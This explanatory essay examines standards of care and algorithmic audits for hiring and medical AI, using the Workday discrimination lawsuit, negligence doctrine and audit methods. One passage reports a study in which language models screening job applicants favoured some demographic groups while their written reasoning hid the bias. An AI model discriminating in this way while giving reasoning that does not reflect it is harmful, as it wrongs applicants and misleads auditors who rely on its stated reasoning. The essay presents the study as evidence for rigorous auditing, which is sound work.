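# Standards of Care and Algorithmic Audits: Why They Remain Rare and Miss Sociotechnical Harms

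## What standards of care, audits and sociotechnical harms are

Standards of care and algorithmic audits are two ways to hold the people who build and use algorithmic systems accountable for harm. A standard of care is the level of caution that a person or profession must meet, and others can judge their conduct against it when something goes wrong. An algorithmic audit assesses an algorithmic system against stated expectations. Medicine, engineering and finance relied on such tools long before anyone applied them to software that ranks job applicants or estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. Critics say that few organisations carry out algorithmic audits, and that the audits miss sociotechnical harms, which arise from a system together with the institutions and people around it, not from the model alone.

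### A rejected job applicant

Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday, an American human-resources software company, and was rejected every time. In 2023 he sued Workday in federal court, claiming discrimination by race, age and disability. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, describes one of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills in a job posting with those in a CV and gives the employer a rating of strong, good, fair or low. Workday is the vendor, which makes and sells the system. The employer is the deployer, which uses the system on people and decides whether to switch the feature on. No court has yet ruled on whether the tools discriminate.

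Much of Mobley's three-year-old lawsuit has been about who is answerable to him. In January 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, dismissed his first complaint, partly because it did not make clear "what or whose specific use of the tools" he was objecting to (Proskauer, 2024), but she let him amend it. Before a hearing that May, according to Workforce Bulletin, the court asked both sides whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold a service that screened out every graduate of historically Black colleges. In July, as Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) recounts, the court held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday acts as its customers' agent. By contrast, the court said, if an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everybody over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent,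 because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire.

Workday still denies having that role. In its November 2026 filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), it calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" at issue and says that recruiters at each employer choose whom to reject. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the great majority of them. It adds that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from the nearly 500 that had not. If that holds up, it supports Workday's case. It also suggests that applicants can see little of the process, since the same silence could come from a model, a recruiter or a full inbox. The court will hear the motions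 on 9 March 2027.

### Actor and forum

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the institutions of the European Union, the political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. Courts, parliaments, audit offices, professional bodies and individual journalists can all serve as forums. Bovens objected to looser uses of the word, often as a synonym for openness or decent behaviour.

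Bovens deliberately keeps the definition narrow. Publishing information makes a company transparent, but Bovens does not count that as accountability, because no particular forum has to scrutinise the information. Bovens also distinguishes accountability, which mostly concerns past conduct, from consulting people before a decision, which is participation. Scholars disagree about whether the definition should include sanctions. Bovens sides with those who consider the possibility of consequences essential, because without it the actor is only handing over information. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. Ombudsmen and audit offices usually expose failings and leave parliament to apply pressure, and software auditors are often in a similar position.

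A rejection email meets almost none of these conditions. It gives an outcome without a justification, and nobody is in a position to question it. Mobley's lawsuit imposes the missing relation, because the court is a forum that can question Workday, and Workday may have to pay.

In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) apply this account to machine learning, meaning software whose behaviour comes more from patterns in data than from rules a programmer wrote. They take four questions from Bovens.

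People who did not directly cause a harm can still be accountable for it if they have the money to repair it, the knowledge to explain it or the rank to take charge of it. Workday might therefore be accountable even if a recruiter made every final decision.

For what? It could be one rejection, a hundred of them, or a pattern across everyone over 40 that no single rejection reveals.

To whom? Mobley has an obvious claim, but the forum can also include lawyers, advocacy groups, regulators, professional societies and the press.

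Under which circumstances? This covers what the actor owes the forum, such as an explanation, replies to its questions or submission to its judgement.

Bovens's own list is slightly different, and its last question is why the actor feels bound to give an account. Possible answers include hierarchy, contract and free choice, as in voluntary audits. Drawing on moral philosophy, Cooper and colleagues add that those who caused harm through faulty action are nearly always candidates for the accountable actor, and that those who suffered it nearly always deserve a place in the forum. Under Bovens's definition alone, a vendor could be fully accountable to a regulator even if rejected applicants were told nothing.

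### Four barriers

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, one of the paper's four authors, warned in 1996 that computers were eroding accountability. Nissenbaum started from Joel Feinberg's analysis, in which people are to blame for a harm if their faulty actions caused it. Four features of computing make this kind of blame hard to assign or easy to dodge, which Nissenbaum called many hands, "bugs", the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. Cooper and colleagues examine how machine learning has changed each one.

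The problem of many hands is the difficulty of finding the responsible person when many people contributed to an outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, the person at fault tends not to be the one who directly causes the harm, as when a user sets off a harm that stems from a designer's mistake. Machine learning involves even more people. One group decides what the model should predict, another gathers data, others train many versions and pick the one that scores best on a measure they chose, and still others deploy and monitor it. Often they start with a general-purpose model from another company. Workday, for example, says that two different companies built the three challenged features of its product and trained them on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. Still, Cooper and colleagues regard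 tracing a harm to its origin through such a chain as a technical problem that people can solve.

Because everyone expects bugs, Nissenbaum argued, programmers could present them as a natural hazard for which nobody is at fault. She used the word for errors of modelling and design as well as of coding. The excuse can become less convincing once good tools exist for catching a certain error, because leaving it in starts to look negligent. Machine learning makes the excuse easier to sustain, because error is part of how it works. Engineers who see a model reach 100% accuracy usually suspect that it has overfitted, or learned its training examples too closely to handle new ones. If Candidate Skills Match rated a well-qualified applicant "low", a vendor could fairly reply that any statistical tool makes some mistakes. That reply leaves open how many mistakes were acceptable, who decided so, and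 whether they fall more heavily on older people.

Nissenbaum compares blaming the computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which played a part in causing the death but intended nothing. Calling systems "intelligent" makes this mistake more tempting, and so does mathematics. If a model's errors stay within a guaranteed rate, its makers can treat that rate as a fact about the system, even though people chose it. Cooper and colleagues give the example of Northpointe, whose tool scores defendants for risk. Faced with evidence of bias, the company replied that different mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible, and pointed to one by which its tool showed no bias.

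In Mobley's case the vendor, Workday, places responsibility on humans instead. Cooper and colleagues call this treating the human user as scapegoat, and give the example of Tesla and accidents involving its Autopilot driving feature. Whether the label fits Workday depends on facts that the court has not found, such as whether recruiters read every application or open only those marked "strong".

Ownership without liability describes an industry that holds strong property rights in its products while its licence terms disclaim responsibility for what they do. Vendors of machine learning systems have also cited trade secrets to keep independent auditors out. In May 2026 the job applicants suing Workday asked for its customers' applicant data, and the court refused because they had not shown that Workday controls it. Strydom explains that the data belongs to the employers under the standard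 contract. The same ruling held that Workday's bias testing of Candidate Skills Match is privileged, since its lawyers had curated the data and used the results to give legal advice. Legal privilege is not a property right, but it also kept evidence from the applicants.

The barriers can also work together. Cooper and colleagues describe how a company can defend an individual error by saying that the model performs within its guarantee, then call the error a bug if nobody accepts that defense. But they do not think the barriers are permanent. Many computer scientists treated unfair discrimination as a fault to correct, rather than dismissing it as another inevitable bug, and built training methods meant to cope with biased data.

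### How the tools fit together

A standard of care describes how careful work is done, so that a court or other body judging the work can tell a blameless accident from a failure. For a hiring tool, it might require the vendor to test the tool on applicants of different ages before selling it, and the employer to check that its own settings do not exclude qualified people. Courts enforce such standards through negligence law in some fields, while in others the standards are found in professional codes.

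Documentation means structured records of how people made a dataset, model or system and how others should use it. A datasheet documents a dataset, and a model card documents a model. In an impact assessment, an organisation records the effects it expects a system to have, usually before deployment.

Definitions of an audit vary, mostly over independence. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, quotes a recent book's definition, which requires only a "rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the claims, expectations or standards that apply to a system. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, use a stricter definition, in which the assessor must be separate from the team that built the system and the purpose must be accountability. They class any auditor with a contract with the target as internal, even an outside firm. In plainer usage, an organisation's own staff carry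 out an internal audit and an outsider with no stake in the result carries out a third-party audit, so a hired firm fits neither category neatly.

The standard sets the expectation, documents record the work, an audit compares the work with the expectation, and a forum, such as a court, acts on the result. The Workday case shows two ways this process can fail. First, somebody tested Candidate Skills Match for bias, but the results are privileged, so the court and the applicants cannot use them. Second, Workday says that the plaintiffs' own expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it.

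Cooper and colleagues use "standards of care" more broadly than this, to include audits and documentation. They value all of these for making expectations concrete enough that people can contest departures from them. But they say standards of care do not guarantee accountability on their own, and they describe impact assessments as an attempt to fill the gap by spelling out who answers to whom. Diakopoulos similarly says that audits produce information that a forum still has to understand and use. The evidence so far supports this caution. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic papers on audits from 2018 to 2022, also examined audits by journalists, regulators, law firms and others, and found that only some audits led to the changes their authors wanted.

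Cooper and colleagues argue that it would help to audit at each stage of development, instead of once at the end, and to impose strict liability, under which a company pays for certain harms even if nobody proves fault. They distinguish liability, which means compensating the victim, from accountability, which means coming forward to answer for what happened.

### Harms that a model does not cause alone

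Suppose a screening tool gives older applicants slightly lower ratings because their CVs describe the same skills in older vocabulary. Busy recruiters open only the applications marked "strong", so the small difference in ratings becomes a large difference in interviews. Finding the full harm from this bias would require examining both the model and what the recruiters do with its ratings.

Exclusion can be even harder to see. For example, a blind applicant whose screen reader cannot operate the online form may give up before submitting it. The software never scores her, so she is missing from the data an auditor would later examine. The audit could correctly report that, among the applicants it counted, disabled people were selected at the same rate as others.

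Audits can examine more than the model. Birhane and colleagues describe one that studied child welfare algorithms through workshops with front-line workers and affected families. They also warn, in a line Diakopoulos repeats, that some of AI's effects on society are not suited to auditing at all.

Sociotechnical harms do not fit existing legal categories well either. A legally cognizable harm is one for which a court or regulator will grant a remedy. Cooper and colleagues include bodily injury and lost property, but call privacy violations, manipulation and automated discrimination "not-yet-legally-cognizable". That now looks too sweeping for discrimination, since Mobley is suing under existing civil rights statutes and the court has let much of the case proceed. The blind applicant who never finished the form might find it harder to show what happened to her and who did it.

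### Where the views part

Supporters of a standard of care want the builders of algorithmic systems to owe the public a duty like that of doctors and engineers, enforced by professional discipline or the courts. Supporters of independent audits would rather measure what a system does to people, for instance by comparing how often it selects members of different groups. Others favour documentation and internal assessment, largely because insiders can still change a system before it hurts anyone. Critics say all three tools miss bias and exclusion by design, because whoever sets the expectations also decides which harms to look for.

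They disagree mainly on five questions. Are audits rare because nobody requires companies to do them? Does passing an audit show that people are being treated fairly? Who can audit, with what access and how much independence? Can the law recognise harms outside its existing categories? Do stronger mandates work better than weak ones?

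## The case for a professional and legal standard of care

Licensing boards can stop doctors and structural engineers from practising if their work is careless, and the people they injure can sue. Most people who build algorithmic systems have no licence and face little risk of a negligence suit. Supporters of a standard of care want to hold them accountable in similar ways.

In *Data-Informed Duties in AI Development* (2019), the legal scholar Frank Pasquale argues for a standard of care. He argues that companies that rely on faulty data should have to compensate the people they harm, and that regulators should guide non-specialist judges by writing standards for collecting and using data.

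Part of the appeal of a standard of care is that legislators don't have to foresee very much. A statute that lists required tests goes out of date, whereas "reasonable care" covers whatever a careful developer would do now. If dermatologists report that diagnostic software misses cancers on dark skin, a developer who ignores the reports is failing to take reasonable care, without any new law. A professional duty could also help individual employees. An engineer who refuses to sign off an unsafe bridge can tell her employer that her licence is at stake, but a data scientist who wants another month of testing can't make that argument.

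### Negligence, step by step

In common-law countries, the standard of care is mainly a concept in negligence law. Suppose a company trains software to rate photographs of moles, using mostly images of light skin, and sells it. The software rates a dark-skinned woman's melanoma as harmless, her doctor sends her home, and the cancer spreads. To win damages from the company, she has to prove four things.

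She must show that the company owed her a duty of care. Courts readily find such a duty when a product could foreseeably injure someone physically, even if the victim never dealt with the maker, but they are much more reluctant when the only loss is money.

She must also prove breach, which means that the company took less care than the law demands. The level of care the law demands is called the standard of care.

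Causation is often harder to prove. She has to show that careful testing would have revealed the fault, that the company would then have fixed it or warned doctors, and that her own doctor would have acted differently. If he never looked at the rating, her claim fails. The last element is damage, meaning a loss that the court recognises, such as bodily injury.

For most people the standard of care is that of a reasonable person. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case of 1837, a farmer built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages and ignored warnings that it might catch fire. It did, and the fire destroyed the cottages. His lawyers argued that he had honestly used his best judgement, but the court held him to the caution of a prudent man. Under this standard, a jury can hear evidence of what others in the same trade usually do, but may still decide that the whole trade is careless.

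Courts compare professionals with a competent member of their profession, which demands far more than ordinary prudence, but they largely let the profession define competence. In *Bolam* (1957), an English judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what he did. Many American courts similarly rely on expert testimony about customary practice. English courts now defer to the profession slightly less. Since 1997 judges have been able to reject illogical professional opinions, and in 2015 the UK Supreme Court stopped letting doctors decide which risks to tell patients about.

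Under a professional standard, developers would therefore need more skill and would also have more say over what counts as careful. People who want software developers treated like doctors tend to be thinking of the skill requirement.

### What a precaution is worth

In 1947 an American appeals court had to decide whether a barge owner should have kept someone on board a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank. The judge, Learned Hand, wrote that the answer depended on three quantities: the probability P of an accident, the loss L if it happened, and the burden B of the precaution. The owner is negligent for leaving the precaution out if

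B < P × L

Suppose the mole company could test its software separately on light, medium and dark skin for $50,000. Without the test, the software has a 2% chance of missing cancers in one group and causing $5 million of injury. P × L is then 2% of $5 million, or $100,000. That is more than the test would cost, so the company owes its patients the test.

Strictly, P should be the amount by which the test lowers the risk. If the test would catch only half of such faults, it prevents an expected loss of $50,000, the same as its cost, and the case for requiring it is no longer clear. Courts rarely do this arithmetic, and judges usually just tell juries to apply a standard of reasonable care. The company also can't know P well until it runs the test, but it can't rely entirely on that ignorance, because courts ask what a careful company would have found out.

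The formula gives a strange result when courts do not compensate the harm. Suppose, using the same numbers, that testing a hiring tool costs $50,000 and there is a 2% chance that the tool will wrongly reject enough older applicants to cost them $5 million in wages. The applicants have no contract with the vendor and no physical injury, so in many American states they would struggle to recover anything in negligence. If the court sets L at zero, P × L is also zero. By that measure even a $1 test is not worth doing, so negligence law would never require any precaution against the harm, however likely or cheap to prevent.

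Counting only part of the loss can have the same effect. If the court recognised only $2 million of the $5 million, P × L would fall to $40,000, and the vendor could lawfully skip the test. Other laws can account for some of the omitted loss, which is one reason Derek Mobley is suing Workday under discrimination statutes.

A standard of care is flexible about which precautions a developer must take, but it applies only to harms that courts already recognize, which is an uncomfortable result for its supporters.

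### Why there is no software malpractice law

Malpractice is negligence by a professional. Courts in the United States have generally refused to apply the concept to software developers, and the field has done little to encourage courts to do so.

Almost nobody needs a licence to write software. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, but the following year the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society of computer scientists, opposed licensing as premature. A national licensing exam in software engineering opened in 2013, but its organisers dropped it in 2019 after only 81 people had sat it.

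Developers also have no settled custom for an expert witness to describe. Surgeons largely agree on how to prepare for an operation, but two good teams of developers may test the same kind of product quite differently, and machine learning methods change within a few years.

Contracts block many of the remaining claims, because courts often enforce the disclaimers that Cooper and colleagues criticise. In *Mortenson v. Timberline* (2000), a fault in bidding software led a building contractor to submit a bid $1.95 million too low. The software company already knew about the fault, but the Supreme Court of Washington upheld a licence term that limited the contractor's remedy to the price of the software.

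Someone who never signed a contract, such as a job applicant, faces the economic loss rule instead. The rule varies by state, but it bars negligence claims for purely financial losses. Courts adopted it partly to avoid unlimited liability, since one error can cost money to thousands of people unknown to the defendant. Software can spread a small error widely, so courts have reason to apply the rule to it.

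In *Software as a Profession* (2020), Bryan Choi, who teaches law and computer science at Ohio State University, argues that the law treats doctors and lawyers specially because their work is essential and often goes badly even when they are careful. Choi thinks courts have been wrong to focus on licences and degrees, which do not explain this treatment. A patient's death does not show that the surgeon was careless, and a jury can't easily say what the surgeon should have done, so the court turns to the profession's own customs. Choi says software is similar because nobody knows how to write a large program without errors.

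Choi's proposal would give injured people a way to sue, but it would also protect developers. A developer who followed respectable practice would have a good defence even if the software killed someone. The proposal would also leave the economic loss rule unchanged, so the patient with melanoma would gain more from software malpractice law than the rejected job applicant would.

### Do codes of ethics change what developers do?

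Professions usually have a code of ethics, and computing has had several. Under the current ACM code, from 2018, members should avoid harm, be fair and not discriminate, and thoroughly evaluate the risks of their systems, with extra care for machine learning. The code binds only ACM members, and the harshest penalty for breaking it is expulsion, which doesn't prevent someone from working as a developer.

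Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested the ACM code's influence in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short stories, each ending in an ethical decision. They told some participants to consider the code and used the rest as a control group. They observed no difference between the two groups' answers.

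This experiment measured the effect of showing people a code when nothing was at stake if they ignored it, so it doesn't show what would happen if breaking the code could end a career. Research on companies in general suggests that enforcement matters a lot. In *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010), Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño combined the results of many earlier studies of unethical choices at work. Once they accounted for other features of the workplace, having a code made no detectable difference, but enforcing one was associated with fewer unethical choices. Most of these studies were correlational, so well-run companies might be better at both enforcement and ethics. Still, the results fit the supporters' view that a code needs to be enforced by a licensing board or a court.

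*Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics* (Choi, 2021) examines how professional codes relate to malpractice law. Courts judge malpractice by what competent practitioners actually do, so a code that few developers live up to would carry limited weight. Similarly, under the model rules of conduct for American lawyers, a breach is not in itself grounds for a client to sue, though it can be evidence that the lawyer fell short of the applicable standard.

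### The existing substitutes

In the meantime developers have a collection of frameworks and sector rules, most of them voluntary.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A company following it would decide who is responsible for a system, identify the people it might affect, measure the risks and then act on them. The framework is voluntary, and NIST does not punish companies that ignore it. It has legal force only when a statute or a contract refers to it.

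ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Unlike the NIST framework, it comes with certification, so an outside body can check whether a company meets it. It is also voluntary unless a customer insists on it, and a company that fails may lose its certificate and perhaps the customer. The certificate covers the company's management system, so a certified company's hiring tool could still make many mistakes about older people.

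Banks once looked like the best example of a working standard for models, because American regulators issued detailed guidance in 2011 and their examiners visit banks regularly. This April, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced that guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Much of the new advice is what supporters of a standard of care would want. Under it, banks should normally validate a model before using it, including those from vendors who keep their code secret. They should also have the model challenged by experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get it changed.

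But the guidance is not enforceable. The Federal Reserve states that ignoring it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. The guidance is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI as too new. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. If a lending model wrongly turns down reliable borrowers, the bank loses some interest and perhaps pays a fine. The borrowers' losses are not obviously part of the calculation, so the problem of L recurs, because the bank decides what to count.

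Medical devices have much tougher rules. Software that analyses a medical image, like the mole software, generally counts as a device in the United States, and its maker must follow the quality rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the maker breaks those rules, the FDA can seize its products and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. But regulation of this kind can also limit patients' ability to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred most state-law claims for damages over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest form of approval. Most devices reach the market by easier routes and remain more open to lawsuits.

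### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

Colorado came closest to writing a general standard of care for algorithmic systems into American law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination". It covered AI that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care and a few other services.

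The act also gave companies a fairly clear way to show they had been careful. Developers had to give their customers documentation about the training data, the system's limits and how they had tested for discrimination. Deployers had to run a risk management programme, complete an annual impact assessment and let people appeal adverse decisions. If a company followed the act and the attorney general's rules, a court would presume it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

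The act would have given the voluntary frameworks some force by making the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 criteria for judging whether a deployer's programme was reasonable. A company that had broken the law could also defend itself by showing that it had found the violation through its own testing, internal review or user feedback, had fixed it, and otherwise complied with those frameworks or an equivalent. In practice, reasonable care would have meant good procedures and records, and the act did not require companies to hire an independent auditor.

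The act's duty also covered only discrimination, which the Colorado General Assembly defined as unlawful treatment or impact on grounds such as age, race, disability or limited English. A tool that rejected people at random would have worked very badly but might not have breached the duty. A rejected applicant could not sue under the act either. Judges in negligence cases can sometimes adopt a safety statute as the standard of care, but the legislators wrote that their act provided no basis for private lawsuits.

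Nobody ever had to meet the standard. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill in May 2024 with reservations, and it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. According to Workforce Bulletin, a special session of the legislature in August 2025 delayed it until 30 June. A federal lawsuit followed. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce the act that summer while its replacement was pending. Polis signed the replacement in May. Writing on 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes the 2024 act as "never implemented".

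The replacement, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It contains no duty of reasonable care and no longer requires a risk management programme or an impact assessment. Developers must still tell deployers what a system is for, what kinds of data they trained it on and what its known limits are. Deployers must tell people that they use such a system and explain its role in any adverse decision within 30 days of that decision. The person can then correct factual errors in the data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

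Only the attorney general can enforce these obligations. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, if he thinks it can be fixed and it was neither knowing nor repeated. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

The state's rules for applying the act were still in draft in October. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked for at least another year. The attorney general had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw objected that the offer was not binding and did not define these words. Companies could make much the same complaint about "reasonable care", whose meaning they might learn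 only after a court had ruled on it.

One part of the new act does serve the supporters' aims. It confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, with fault shared according to how much each contributed. It also generally voids contract terms that make one party cover liability for the other's discrimination, so a vendor in Colorado will find it harder to shift all the liability to the employer. Complying with the act is no defence to a claim under any other law.

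### Europe's liability without fault

For at least some harms, the European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and cloud software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. In the United States, by contrast, product liability for software has barely existed.

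Under the directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Our patient could sue the mole company without knowing how it had tested the software. If she had a plausible case, a court could order the company to disclose evidence, and would presume a defect if the company refused. The company could not disclaim this liability in its terms of service. It could also be liable for faults in later updates, and for failing to supply security updates needed to keep the software safe.

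This removes the argument about breach and much of the need for a standard of care, but it doesn't help the job applicant. The directive compensates death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. According to its preamble, pure economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability on their own. The European Commission also proposed a directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, which might have reached further, but withdrew it in 2025.

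### When the whole industry is careless

If courts judge developers by what other developers do, an industry with poor practices can set itself a low standard. Suppose hardly any hiring-software vendors test their tools on older applicants. An expert could truthfully testify that a vendor that skipped the test had followed normal practice, and each vendor would have less reason to be the first to start testing.

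The usual reply cites the *T.J. Hooper* case, which Judge Learned Hand decided in 1932. In March 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Most tug companies did not supply radios at the time, but Hand ruled that this was no excuse, because courts ultimately decide what care requires. Radios were cheap and useful, he reasoned, and "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting such devices.

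By that reasoning, a court could find an entire industry negligent for not running a $50,000 test. But *The T.J. Hooper* concerned ordinary negligence, and courts usually defer to custom in professional malpractice cases. Supporters who want developers treated exactly like doctors would therefore give up some of the protection Hand's ruling offers.

Choi's later paper, *AI Malpractice* (2024), tries to address this. It argues that courts should defer to custom where a service is essential, the danger is severe and nobody can state a uniform duty. Conventional software meets those conditions, but AI did not yet seem to, partly because society could still manage without it. For now, Choi would hold developers of AI models to ordinary reasonable care, which leaves judges free to find the industry's customs careless. But the claim that society can manage without AI weakens as more people come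 to depend on it. If courts followed Choi's test, developers might gain the protection of custom just as their systems became more important.

Judges have occasionally overruled doctors too. Barbara Helling was 32 when her ophthalmologists discovered that she had glaucoma, after years of treating her for trouble with her contact lenses. They had not measured her eye pressure earlier because the profession did not routinely test people under 40, among whom only about one in 25,000 has the disease. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington held them negligent anyway. The test was cheap and harmless, and the court thought the rare younger patient deserved the same protection as an older one. A developer who tests only on the largest groups of users, because problems in the others hardly affect the average, makes a similar choice to the ophthalmologists. Washington's legislature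 passed a statute the next year meant to restore the profession's own standard, and few courts elsewhere have followed the decision.

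## The case for independent audits that measure outcomes

Barbara Helling's ophthalmologists could have caught her glaucoma years earlier by measuring the pressure in her eyes. Supporters of independent audits want outsiders to take similar measurements of algorithmic systems, such as how often a hiring tool rejects older applicants.

They argue that independent audits of outcomes are the most dependable check available because they don't rely on the company's honesty. A vendor can publish an ethics policy, document its data carefully and still sell a tool that rejects qualified people. An auditor can test the tool without trusting the vendor's claims by sending it a few thousand applications and counting the rejections. She also doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate, or wait for developers to agree on what counts as careful work.

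### Testing landlords and employers

*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces the audit method to American civic groups of the 1940s and 1950s, which worked with researchers to measure racial discrimination. These groups had no civil rights statutes to enforce, so they used the results to persuade and sometimes discussed them with the businesses they had tested. In the 1970s the Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large studies in which real people looked for homes.

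In a paired test, a Black tester and a white tester with similar incomes ask the same agent about the same flat. One pair of visits proves little, since someone may have rented the flat in between. But if agents keep turning away the Black tester over several hundred pairs, chance is no longer a good explanation.

Two testers never match perfectly, though, and an agent may react to one tester's manner. Many researchers therefore switched to fictitious written applications, where they control every word. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with made-up CVs bearing randomly assigned names. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names.

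Such studies usually stop at the callback, partly because a fake candidate at an interview could take a real candidate's place. Vecchione and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring, only 13 of which went as far as job offers. The analysis found substantial further discrimination after the callback, so most of the studies probably understated the problem.

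### Five ways to audit an algorithm

An auditor can send software thousands of queries in an afternoon, far more than a letting agent would answer. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) set out ways to detect discrimination on internet platforms in *Auditing Algorithms*, and auditors can now choose from several designs.

One way to measure outcomes is to run the system on cases whose right answers are already known. To audit the mole-rating software, for example, an auditor could collect photographs of moles that pathologists had diagnosed, and compare how often the software missed a cancer on light and on dark skin. This gives an error rate for each group, but it doesn't show whether doctors follow the ratings. It also works badly where nobody knows the right answer, such as who would have been good at a job.

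Paired inputs avoid that difficulty. The auditor submits the same CV twice, changing only the name, and if the scores differ consistently, the name caused the difference. The weak point is the choice of name, which may suggest class or age as well as race.

Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks used this design on language models in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They had models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash decide which applicants to interview. When they added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, even though earlier studies had suggested that a simple instruction not to discriminate was enough to remove bias. Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over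 white ones and women over men.

The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this bias, so an auditor who had only read the reasoning would have missed it. An auditor who had tested only a bare prompt would have missed it too. The developers have since replaced these models, and the study was not wholly independent because Marks works for Anthropic, which makes Claude. But the study is a good reason to test a hiring tool with the settings and instructions that the employer uses.

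Some systems respond to a person's history, so auditors can learn little from a single query. Instead, they write programs that pose as users, known as sock puppets. In *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*, Asplund, Eslami and colleagues (2020) built browsing profiles for simulated people of different races and genders and recorded the adverts they received. The simulated white users saw more adverts for housing, while the simulated African American users saw more for predatory rent-to-own schemes. Because the researchers controlled the profiles, they could tie the difference to race. However, they couldn't fully reproduce the browsing of a real person with years of varied searches.

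Real users can also donate their data. The Markup, an American news outlet, recruited a panel of people to install a browser that recorded what Facebook and YouTube showed them. Diakopoulos considers donated data better evidence of what people experience than simulation. It is weaker evidence of causes, because any two users differ in hundreds of ways. Volunteers also may not resemble other users.

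Donations can also help with systems that outsiders cannot query. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) describes how legal aid organisations in Missouri prepared for a proposed algorithm for allocating home care. The organisations and outside researchers worked with nurses, who filled in assessments for 1,200 patients. They then used the assessments to estimate how the algorithm would affect people's care.

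The most direct evidence of outcomes is in the deployer's own records, which list who applied and what happened to them. New York City requires an analysis of such records for some hiring tools. But the auditor again has to trust the company, at least to hand over complete records. The records also leave out people like the blind applicant who gave up on the online form, and they may not include applicants' race or disability.

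### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Auditors who have such records usually begin with two simple calculations:

selection rate = people selected ÷ people who applied

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening tool selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8.

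In 1978 the main US federal agencies concerned with job discrimination adopted guidelines that included the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, the agencies would generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure disadvantages a group. The tool in this example has a ratio of exactly 0.8, so it passes. If it had selected 39 women, the ratio would be 0.78 and it would fail. Bertrand and Mullainathan's employers would also have failed, with a ratio of about 0.67.

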